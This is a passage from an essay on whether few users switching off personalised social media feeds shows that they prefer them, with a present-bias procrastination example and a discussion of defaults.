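If few people switch personalisation off, the simplest explanation is that most prefer a personalised feed. Many of them may well prefer one, since participants in one TikTok experiment enjoyed their feed less when it was less personalised.

But people may also not know the option exists, or may have tried it and found a feed the platform had made little effort to improve. Those who tried it might have preferred the feed without profiling if it had been better.

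Procrastination can also keep people from changing a setting that they want to change. Suppose switching off personalisation takes a user 5 units of effort, and each later day without it is worth 1 unit to them. They count everything after today at half its value. If they switch today, the effort counts as 5. If they wait until tomorrow, the effort counts as 2.5 and the lost day as 0.5, for a total of 3. Waiting seems better, and it will seem better again tomorrow. A naive user who always expects to switch the next day will never do it, although switching today would leave them 25 units better off after 30 days. Someone without this bias would switch at once, since waiting would only lose them a day's benefit.

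Convenience also seems to matter, since most participants in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues used the screen-time limits the researchers offered. Limiting screen time is a different choice from giving up personalisation, and the participants had volunteered for a study of their phone use. But the result shows that people who leave their settings alone may still want help controlling their phone use.

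The choice to switch personalisation back on after turning it off is also hard to interpret. Users may have learned that the unpersonalised feed was worse, or they may have given in to the temptation they were trying to avoid. Asking them the next morning whether they are glad they switched back could help distinguish these explanations.

Defaults are a poor guide to preferences for the same reasons. If most parents in New York never give consent, that won't prove they oppose personalised feeds, just as low take-up in Europe does not prove that adults want them.
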